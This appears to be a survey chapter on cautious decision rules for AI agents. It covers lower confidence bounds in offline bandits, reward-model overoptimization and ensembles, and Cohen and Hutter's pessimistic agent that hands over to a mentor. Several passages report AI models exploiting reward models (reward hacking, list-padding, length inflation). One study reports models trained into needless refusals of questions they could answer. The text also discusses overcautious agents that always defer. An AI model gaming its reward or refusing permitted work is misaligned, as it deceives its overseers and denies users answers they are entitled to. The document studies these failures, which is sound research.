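The paper also finds a case in which LCB is not the best rule. If the best option makes up more than half the record, the agent can ignore the results and copy the most frequent option. With a share of two thirds, the expected loss from copying is at most 0.003 after 100 entries and keeps falling exponentially, whereas LCB guarantees only the much slower rate of √(1/N). A very large penalty would turn LCB into this copying rule, but copying fails completely when the best option's share drops below half, and no single penalty achieves the best rate in both cases. This conflict disappears when the agent faces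 at least two kinds of case with separate records, such as easy and hard bugs. LCB is then optimal up to logarithmic factors, however much of the data came from an expert.

### Why the worst case doesn't favour pessimism

An optimistic agent adds the margin to each estimate, where a pessimistic one subtracts it, and picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). Xiao and colleagues found little difference between the two rules in the worst case, even though optimism seems reckless when the agent can't learn from the result.

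They treat the rules as one family. Each scores an option by its average plus α/√n, where n is the number of observations. A negative α gives LCB, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive α gives UCB. The argument used above for LCB also works for the other two. When every true value lies within b of its average, the possible losses are:

| Rule | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| LCB | 2 × b of the best option |
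| Greedy | b of the best option + b of the chosen option |
| UCB | 2 × b of the chosen option |

An adversary who sets the true values can make the least-tried option either the best one or the one the agent wrongly picks. The limits for LCB and UCB can then reach twice that option's penalty, while the greedy rule's limit is between one and two times the penalty. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do much better in the worst case, so all three are "minimax optimal" up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The result holds even for an agent that adds a margin for some options and subtracts one for others.

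The two papers define the worst case differently, which is why this result seems to clash with the finding that LCB clearly beats the greedy rule when the best option makes up most of the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix the best option's share of the data and then look for the hardest problem. Xiao and colleagues fix only the number of observations of each option, so their worst case can be a problem in which the best option was barely tried.

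On particular problems, the rules perform very differently. In simulations with 100 options, LCB did best when 30% of the data came from the best option or the tenth best. UCB did best when the data contained very few trials of the good options and many of the others.

To find out which situation is more common, Xiao and colleagues suppose that m of the k options, picked at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. They show that the limit on LCB's loss is lower than the limit on UCB's with a probability of at least

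1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

The fraction is the chance that the m well-recorded options are exactly the m worst, the only case in which UCB's limit can match LCB's. The formula gives 1/2 for two options with one well recorded, and 0.996 for ten options with five well recorded. The same comparison holds between LCB and the greedy rule.

The formula compares upper limits on the losses, and a rule with a higher limit may still lose less in practice. Xiao and colleagues therefore also simulated the losses themselves. With two options, LCB and UCB each won on half the problems. As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which LCB beat both other rules quickly approached 1.

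The assumption of random coverage probably understates LCB's advantage when competent people produced the record, since they will have used good options more often than bad ones. It overstates that advantage when the best option is new. For example, UCB is favoured when an agent has records of old tools but hardly any of a better one released last month.

### No rule wins on every problem

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every problem. Their proof uses two problems, each with two options. The first option is better by a certain gap in one problem, and the second is better by the same gap in the other. A rule that gives the first option a small head start does better on the first problem, while one that favours the second option does better on the second problem. No single rule can match both, and the ratio between a rule's loss and that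 of the rule suited to the problem can be made arbitrarily large.

The theorem is about ratios, however, and the losses in its proof are tiny. With 100 observations of each option, a true gap of 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the greedy rule picks the worse option less than once in a trillion times. A rule that adds 0.1 to the better option's estimate makes that mistake about 200 times less often, but the improvement is negligible in practice. The theorem shows that no rule is best in every case, but it doesn't show that the choice of rule matters much in cases like this one. The choice matters more when coverage is uneven, because LCB can then miss a good option and UCB can pick a bad one.

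Yin and Wang do claim near-optimality problem by problem for their pessimistic method. They use a different standard, local minimaxity, which measures a rule's performance on a problem together with a hard alternative close to it. A rule that does well on one problem only because its bias happens to suit that problem doesn't score well, because the same bias hurts it on the alternative. They also assume that the data cover everything that one optimal policy would do.

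### The criterion that does justify pessimism

Xiao and colleagues propose a standard by which LCB does perform better. They divide the loss on each problem by the problem's difficulty and judge a method by its worst ratio. Difficulty means the error a good statistician would make in estimating the best option's value if told which option is best.

LCB's ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of observations, which grows extremely slowly. The ratios for UCB and the greedy rule have no such limit. The proof uses two options. The better one has more and more data, while the other is worse by 0.1 and has only one observation. That observation stays just as noisy however much data the better option has, so UCB and the greedy rule keep choosing the worse option nearly half the time or more. Their average loss therefore stays above 0.04 while the difficulty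 shrinks towards zero.

Under this criterion, a problem is easier when the record contains more trials of the best option, with difficulty proportional to 1/√n for n trials. A loss therefore counts more when the best option has more recorded trials. In the bug example, missing the familiar method when it is best counts five times as much as an equal loss from missing the new one when that is best, because √100 is five times √4.

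Pessimism typically errs by overlooking a good option with a short record, and this standard discounts that error. The theorem is a rigorous case for LCB if one already accepts the discount, but it gives no reason to accept it. Xiao and colleagues call the result a characterization of pessimism, which works well when the data are informative about the best option's value. An agent that inherits the records of skilled engineers can reasonably expect such data, but an agent whose job is to find something better than current practice has little reason to.

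### The upside that a lower bound ignores

In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) object to LCB even for an agent that can't learn any more. They assume a trustworthy prior and judge a choice by the level its regret will stay below with, say, 95% probability. They prove that penalizing uncertainty always increases this level even in some very simple problems, because an uncertain option may also turn out to be very good.

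Choosing by a lower confidence bound protects the agent from a low value but ignores the value it might pass up. Suppose one option is worth exactly 0.50, and the agent's estimate of the other is normally distributed with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.20. The uncertain option's 95% lower bound is 0.22, so the agent takes the sure 0.50. At the 95% level, the regret from that choice could be as high as 0.38, compared with 0.28 for choosing the uncertain option.

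Mixing the two options equally would reduce the figure to 0.20. Petrik and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses such mixtures, and it beat a standard LCB method on their synthetic problems. But they measure a mixture by its average reward, and an agent that chooses only once gets just one of the options, so mixing makes most sense for an agent that will make the same choice many times.

Whether an agent should choose by the lower bound depends on its goal. If falling below some level would be a disaster, a high lower bound is useful in itself, and missing some upside is acceptable. If the agent just wants good results on average and trusts its prior, the posterior mean already gives the better choice. The objection to LCB is also weaker when nobody can supply a good prior, which was the original reason for using LCB here.

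### When the agent can still learn

Pessimism does more harm when the agent's choices determine what new data it gets. Suppose the coding agent applies the 80% bound to a thousand bugs. It uses the familiar method every time, so the new method stays at three successes in four and its bound stays at 0.301. If the new method really works 75% of the time, the agent loses an average of 0.15 fixes per bug, or about 150 in total, and never discovers its mistake.

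The agent does even worse with the 95% bound, because it hands every bug to the engineer and learns nothing about either method. Fifty more attempts at the same success rate would lift the familiar method's bound above 0.50, but the agent never makes them.

An optimistic agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them. At 95% confidence, the new method's upper bound is above 1 and the familiar method's is 0.72, so the agent tries the new method. Each failure then lowers the new method's average and narrows its margin. After six failures in a row, its upper bound drops to 0.69 and the agent goes back to the familiar method. A pessimistic agent that underrates an option avoids it, and so collects no evidence that could change its estimate. But optimism led to six failures here, and an agent with only ten bugs left may not want to risk that many.

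Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, work out how this trade-off changes with the number of decisions ahead. They measure regret against both the best option and the logging policy, the procedure that produced the existing data. The second comparison matters to an organization replacing a system that already works. For a single decision, LCB and UCB have the same worst-case regret against the best option, but LCB does better against the logging policy unless the data are evenly spread. Over a long run of T decisions, UCB's worst-case regret against the best option grows only as √T, while LCB's grows in proportion to T because LCB may never return to an option it passes over at the start.

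The OTO algorithm uses an exploration budget to switch between LCB and the optimistic rule. It first sets a benchmark slightly below the lower bound of the safest-looking option. Each LCB decision adds the difference between that bound and the benchmark to the budget, and OTO credits the remaining decisions in advance as if LCB were going to make them. Each optimistic choice reduces the budget by the benchmark minus the lower bound of the option it tries. If the budget is large enough for the next optimistic choice, the agent makes it; otherwise, it follows LCB.

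Suppose the familiar method's lower bound is 0.51 and the benchmark is 0.48. With a thousand bugs ahead, the budget starts at about 30. Each trial of an untested method with a lower bound of 0 reduces it by 0.51, which is the 0.48 benchmark plus the 0.03 that a safe decision would have added. The agent could run 58 such trials even if every one failed. With ten bugs ahead, the budget would start at about 0.3, which is too small for even one trial.

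Up to constants and logarithms, OTO's regret against the logging policy is about as low as LCB's guarantee, and its regret against the best option is UCB's plus a term that comes from the budget. A parameter α sets the gap between the benchmark and the safe option's bound. OTO becomes LCB when α is zero and behaves like UCB when α is high, so users still have to decide how much they care about each kind of regret. Values of α between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the experiments. When the number of decisions is unknown, the algorithm starts with an estimate of two and doubles it each time that many decisions have been made.

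Sentenac and colleagues tested this on 20 options, ten with 200 past observations each and ten with none. When the recorded options were the best, LCB did better than UCB over both 200 and 2,000 decisions. They then made one unrecorded option worth 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the recorded ones. LCB still did better over 200 decisions, because UCB chose bad options too often, but UCB was far ahead after 2,000. OTO's results fell between the two. In a second experiment, based on data about mobile ad clicks, OTO came close to the better of the two rules in every setting.

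OTO treats every option as separate, which becomes impractical when there are thousands. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the method to options described by shared features, so a result for one option also helps estimate the value of similar ones. The regret then depends on the number of features instead of the number of options. This version doesn't count reward expected from future decisions, so it relies on the old data at first and explores once its safe choices have accumulated enough reward. That order is probably better for an agent whose work may stop without notice, but exploring first leaves more decisions that can benefit from a discovery.

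### Errors that the penalty misses

Every bound in this section accounts for sampling error, the chance that a run of results was luckier than usual. Each bound assumes that past and future results come from the same source, and that the past results measure the right thing.

The first assumption fails in the advertising experiment. The researchers trained several new models to predict clicks and tested them on advertisements that the existing model had selected. The best new model on that test had an error of 0.566, compared with 0.666 for the existing model. On a representative sample the order reversed, with errors of 0.640 for the new model and 0.394 for the existing one. Choosing by the biased test gave worse results than LCB, UCB or OTO in every setting. A penalty based on the number of observations wouldn't have helped, because all the models were tested on the same advertisements,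 so the penalty would have been the same for each and left the ranking unchanged.

The coding agent has the same problem if the project's owner would reject a fifth of the patches that pass the tests. After 10,000 attempts with a 60% pass rate, the familiar method's 95% lower bound is 0.588, which is above the engineer's 0.50, so the agent chooses the method. But the method's value to the owner is only 0.48, so the engineer is the better choice. More attempts don't correct the error, because they tighten the bound around the pass rate rather than the value to the owner.

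## Using learned reward scores cautiously

The coding agent's tests didn't quite measure what the owner wanted, and developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Nobody can write an automatic test for a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores as the reward. The cautious rules from the last section have counterparts here, but their penalties aren't based on a count of observed outcomes.

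### How a learned score becomes a target

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is usually modeled as 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. Under this formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

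Developers then optimize for high scores in one of two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

As both methods search harder, they more often find answers that the reward model overrates, just as an agent is much more likely to find an overrated plan when it compares a million plans than when it compares ten. This happens even though the reward model remains as accurate on typical answers, because a hard search rarely returns one.

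### The curve of overoptimization

Measuring this effect requires a reference for the true reward, and human labels are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. The search tries to raise a small model's score, called the proxy score, while the large model's score, called the gold score, serves as the true reward.

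They express the strength of the search as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-N sampling, that divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 1.2 for ten answers, 2.4 for a thousand and 3.2 for 60,000. The gold score followed these two curves:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

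The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. How the curve depends on the amount of data was less clear, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work gave no explicit law for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

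Shrinkage alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would follow the shrinkage formula given earlier, with b equal to the gold score's share of the total variance. It would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have another form or that some other effect is involved. The errors may be largest on unusual answers, which a hard search is most likely to find.

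### The minimum, the mean and the spread

A developer who distrusts one reward model can train several and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ of an answer:

- mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- worst case: the lowest of R₁ to Rₖ
- uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean

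The mean isn't a cautious rule, since one scorer's large error can still raise it. The minimum overrates an answer only if every scorer does. The last rule lowers the score when the scorers disagree, and λ sets the size of the reduction. A common variant subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

Suppose three scorers rate two patches for the same bug.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
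|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Patch B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Choice | | A | B | B | A |

Patch A has the higher mean score, and patch B has the higher minimum. If the third scorer has caught a fault in A that the others missed, B is the better choice. If the third scorer is wrong about A, choosing by the minimum rejects a good patch because of one mistaken score.

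The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in the table by ten multiplies the means by ten but the variances by a hundred. With λ still at 0.5, patch A gets 3.0 and patch B gets 5.7, so the choice reverses. A λ that worked for one set of reward models may therefore be far too small or too large for another.

Taking the minimum also requires the scorers to share a zero point. Preference data determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so a reward model could add 1 to every score for a prompt and fit the data equally well. If the third scorer did this, patch A's minimum would be 0.9 and patch B's would be 0.6, so A would win. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

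### Two tests of ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's set-up with public models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold standard and ensembles of five smaller reward models as the scorers. The five models in each ensemble had the same pretrained base and training data and differed only in their random seeds. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the preference labels reversed.

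With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, while the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved on the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large to remove overoptimization, and performance suffered.

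Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

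Ensembles are more useful when their members are pretrained separately. On a summarization task, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when a single large scorer made the selection, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for one with separate pretraining. The formula for combining the ensemble's scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

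Even the most diverse ensembles shared errors, and training amplified them. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and lost their numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. The scorers all overrated these features, so penalizing disagreement between scorers could not discourage the model from producing them.

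The two papers probably differ partly because they judged the scorers against different references. In Coste's experiments, a reward model served as the ground truth, so any bias the small scorers shared with it counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this effect in their results. A separate language model that hadn't seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model trained on the same data as the scorers.

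Using scorers from different developers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average verdict of four models from four developers, including the model being trained, as the reward. This average was smoother than a single model's verdict, but accuracy on school mathematics problems still rose and then fell during training while the reward kept increasing.

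### What disagreement leaves out

The reason takes only a little algebra. Suppose scorer j gives an answer the score

q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the scorers share, and uⱼ is scorer j's own error. Disagreement depends on how far each score lies from the average score. In that subtraction q and c both cancel, leaving only uⱼ minus the average of the individual errors. With J scorers and independent errors,

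- variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

These formulas come from *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). Adding scorers reduces the second term of the error but not Var(c), and the disagreement between scorers does not depend on Var(c).

A lower bound computed from disagreement among scorers can therefore be too high even when the scorers agree closely. Suppose their shared error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and their individual errors have one of 0.1, all normally distributed. With five scorers, a 95% bound that allows only for individual errors subtracts 1.645 × 0.1/√5, or 0.07, from the average score. The true quality should lie below this bound for 5% of answers, but it does for 36%. With a hundred scorers, the margin shrinks to 0.016 and the failure rate rises to 47%. These figures are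 for an answer picked at random. A search for the highest score favours answers with large positive shared errors, so the bound fails more often for the answers it returns.

If the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of ρ, then J scorers are equivalent to only J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five scorers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 2. Afrin and Shihab estimated that an actual panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5. But they measured errors against another learned model, whose own noise looks like an error shared by all four, so the true figure may be higher.

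They also compared the combining rules on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem from a very small language model. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The best single scorer picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the mean of five scorers for 12, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty for 13 each. The difference between the mean and the two cautious rules is well within chance. The test was small and used a weak model, but it provides no evidence that a cautious rule corrects errors that all the scorers share.

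*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as a problem of decision-making under misspecification, where the truth is not among the possibilities the model allows. Using several reward models does not fix this if they all have the same blind spot.

### Pessimism about unusual answers

Another cautious method is to distrust answers that the original language model would rarely write, without measuring disagreement. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and chooses the one with the highest reward score. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, with scores between 0 and 1. No answer is more than N times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single draw. The mean squared error on the chosen answer is therefore at most N × ε², and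 the average error is at most √N × ε. If ε is 0.05, the limit on the average error is 0.5 for 100 answers and 1 for 400, and a limit of 1 guarantees nothing.

A larger N also makes it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, so some intermediate N is best. But even with the ideal N, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

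Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the better rate. It gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is the number that makes the weights average 1. It then picks an answer at random, with a probability equal to the answer's original probability times its weight. Suppose 999 of a thousand sampled patches score 0.5 and one scores 1.0. Best-of-N returns the odd one every time. With β = 0.2, λ is about 0.30, and the weights are about 1.0 for each ordinary patch and 3.5 for the odd one, so the method returns it only 0.35% of the time. Sampling more answers can't push the loss above a fixed limit, because the weights have a ceiling that doesn't depend on N.

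The best β depends on ε and on how well the language model covers good answers, and developers know neither. The researchers reported results for the best β they tried. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N from 8,192 answers lowered a small model's accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Pessimism seems most useful when the reward model is poor.

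In the example with a thousand patches, the method would reject the odd patch just as firmly if it were a brilliant fix. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object to this. They keep the rule of choosing the highest score but first subtract a penalty from each answer:

score − λ × ‖P − T‖².

T is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, a long list of numbers. P is a small network's prediction of T. The network was trained only on typical answers, so its predictions are accurate for familiar answers but poor for strange ones. The squared error between P and T therefore measures how unusual the reward model's representation of the answer is.

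They tested the penalty on a model with 3 billion parameters and varied the number of answers per question (N) up to 512. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and, after the arrow, at N = 512.

| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
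| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Although the network was trained only on school mathematics, the penalty also helped on the other two tasks. The best rule on those tasks was to ignore the reward score and pick the most familiar-looking answer. Using the reward score led to worse choices there, and subtracting the penalty only partly corrected this.

Some of the gain may come from catching format errors rather than from judging quality well. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer ranked first out of a thousand by reward score. The penalty moved it to 996th, and Yu and colleagues suggest this was because the answer didn't give its final result in the required format. A format check might have caught it too.

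This penalty can catch a mistake that every scorer makes, but only if the answer looks unusual. What counts as unusual also changes as the model changes during reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each score a margin of error during training. It uses a conformal method, which sets the margins from the errors on a set of checked examples. The standard guarantee for such margins assumes that new cases resemble the checked ones, but training moves the model's answers away from them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty but deliberately leaves out training against the scores, so it doesn't show which methods would prevent reward hacking.

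### When a strict scorer rejects good answers

Scorers can also share errors in the other direction, and caution makes these worse. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Another language model judged the answers. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. At its normal threshold, the judge accepted 70% to 80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the trained models learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35%.

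The stricter judge accepted only answers that it rated more than 0.98 likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer at 0.96. One of the models correctly answered twelve training questions about capitals of former states, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously got right, although none of them had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it still knew most of the answers.

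Adding more judges didn't help. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When the reward was a majority vote of five equally strict judges, the two trained models still lost 85% and 95% of the category. Taking the judges' minimum score would be even stricter at the same threshold, because one low score would be enough to reject an answer. Overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal, so a developer would notice the loss only by counting refusals for each kind of question.

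### Checking the scorers against something else

Scores alone can't reveal an error that all the scorers share, however many there are. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every scorer's error leaves the scores unchanged. The scores therefore fit both descriptions equally well. Only evidence from outside the panel of scorers, such as a person's verdict or a test of the outcome, can show which is correct.

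Outside evidence also contains errors, and an analyst with only one reference cannot tell its noise from an error that all the scorers share. Two references with independent errors solve this, because their noise cancels on average when the analyst multiplies the two sets of estimated errors. Afrin and Shihab used this method to derive a guaranteed limit on how much the score of a search's chosen option can exceed its true value. On school mathematics, where one reference was the known correct answer, 80 pairs of checked answers gave a limit too wide to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

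When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models as references, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, but we cannot tell which from the scores, and such prompts have no answer key to check them against.

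## Planning for the worst plausible world

A cautious scoring rule lowers the value of one answer or option at a time. But an agent that acts over many steps relies on a model of how the world will respond to its actions, and that model may leave out a disaster. In worst-case planning, the agent therefore keeps several models. It works out each plan's value in each model and picks the plan whose lowest value is highest, which decision theorists call the maximin rule.

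The rule is useful only if the agent ignores some worlds. A disaster is conceivable after any action, so an agent that considered every conceivable world would find all its plans equally worthless. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite an early experiment in which pessimism this extreme did more harm than good. Their agent ignores the least probable worlds.

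### Which worlds count

The agent has a list of world-models. Each one predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, given the history so far and the agent's next action. The agent starts with a prior weight on each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then selects models from the highest weight down until their total weight exceeds a number β. A plan's pessimistic value is its lowest expected reward under any selected model.

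Suppose the coding agent is thinking of restructuring a live service and has three models of what would happen.

| World-model | Weight | Running total | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change works | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| The change slows the service | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| The change destroys customers' data | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0 |

The plan's expected value is 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.838. At β = 0.85, the top model alone is enough, so the pessimistic value is 0.9. At β = 0.95, the agent also needs the second model, and the value falls to 0.4. At β = 0.98, it needs all three, and the value is 0.

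With β at 0.85, the "pessimistic" agent rates the plan more highly than an agent that averages, because it ignores both bad outcomes. With β above 0.97, it treats a 3% chance of disaster the same as a 30% chance. The value it assigns to the plan jumps as models enter or leave the set, whereas a lower confidence bound falls smoothly as the required confidence rises.

Engineers have used worst-case planning for decades, but usually for systems whose behaviour they already know to within some tolerance. Cohen and Hutter point out that to learn such tolerances for every situation, an agent would have to visit them all, including the failures it is supposed to avoid. Their agent doesn't need to know these tolerances, and it may never see the same situation twice.

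### When the agent hands over

An agent that expects the worst of anything new won't learn much by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent keeps weighted lists of both world-models and mentor-models. At each step it draws one of each at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value of the mentor's choices in that world. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own best pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, or if its best pessimistic value is 0.

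Suppose the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, restructuring the service is the agent's best plan, and the engineer's work is worth 0.5 in every model. At β = 0.85 the agent never hands over to the engineer, since 0.5 is less than 0.9, and at β = 0.98 it always does. At β = 0.95 it hands over only when the random amount is below 0.1, which happens 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time it goes ahead with the restructuring, although by its own pessimistic estimate the engineer would do better by 0.1.

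The random handovers exist so the agent can learn from the mentor. The separate rule for a value of 0 is what protects against disaster. That rule works properly only if the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive minimum, because then 0 marks an outcome the agent has never experienced. The next section covers the many other methods that tell an agent when to ask for help without worst-case planning.

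### Three guarantees and a proof

Cohen and Hutter prove three things about this agent:

- in the limit, its own choices are worth at least as much as the mentor's;
- its probability of asking the mentor tends to 0;
- for any event in a broad class, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause that event.

The last of these is the safety result. If the event is a catastrophe the mentor would never cause, the agent probably never will either. The agent's designers don't have to describe the event, or even be able to recognize it.

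The proof uses an imaginary world, called a "doom model", for each event. If the event is the deletion of a company's last backup, which has never happened before, the doom model matches the true world exactly until someone deletes the backup, and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

1. Until the deletion happens, the doom model and the true model make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights.
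2. While the doom model is in the agent's set, an action that deletes the backup has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent will choose something else, or hand over if all its plans are worth 0.
3. The doom model must be in the set whenever its weight is above 1 − β, because the other models can't add up to more than β without it.
4. Misleading evidence could lower its weight for a time, but the probability that the weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.

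If d is the doom model's starting weight, the probability that the agent ever causes the event first is therefore at most

(1 − β)/d.

For a doom model that starts at 0.03, this limit is 0.67 at β = 0.98 and 0.01 at β = 0.9997. For one that starts at one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, so that the evidence shifts weight onto the true model and its doomed copies.

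The agent can learn to do better than its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

### What the proofs assume

The agent's models must include the true world, and its mentor-models must include the mentor's real policy. The list of worlds must also contain a doom model for the event in question. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world that a program can simulate within certain limits of time and memory, which covers any event that can be checked within those limits. The mentor must be trustworthy, and β must be high enough for the event, though nobody can calculate the right level without knowing d. The agent also needs unlimited computing power.

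Demski objected to Bayesian agents because the truth may lie outside all their hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter can answer that their agent's list of hypotheses may include every computable world. But no computer could run an agent with a list that long, and a list short enough to run could still leave out the truth.

The proofs also give no time limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general limit on regret is possible, because a world may contain traps, mistakes that cannot be undone.

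### Too cautious to be useful

Raising β adds doom models for more and more complicated events, until most things worth doing count as unprecedented events. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in a comment on Cohen's 2020 forum post of the same title. He argued that if β is high enough for people to be confident that the agent is safe, the agent may always defer to its mentor and so be useless. Shah noted that Cohen had raised the same worry. The proof that requests for help tend to 0 doesn't remove it, since that might take longer than anyone can wait.

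*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, known as a dogmatic prior. The agent strongly believes that if it departs from a certain policy, it will receive a reward of 0 forever. Suppose the policy earns 0.5 and an alternative would actually earn 1, but the agent puts the probability of punishment at 0.6. It then values the alternative at 0.4, so it never tries it and never learns that its belief was wrong.

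That agent averages over its models, so only a strong false belief can make it get stuck. Under the worst-case rule, even a weak one is enough if it gets into the set of models the agent considers. A mentor can free the agent by departing from the policy without being punished, which refutes the belief. But each departure sets only one precedent, and an agent that needs a precedent for everything may not achieve much more than its mentor.

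Cohen and Hutter's reply is informal. With β close to 0, their agent would plan using its most probable model, and they expect it to beat people at most tasks. Unless performance collapses suddenly as β rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a human mentor. They also suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit those patterns.

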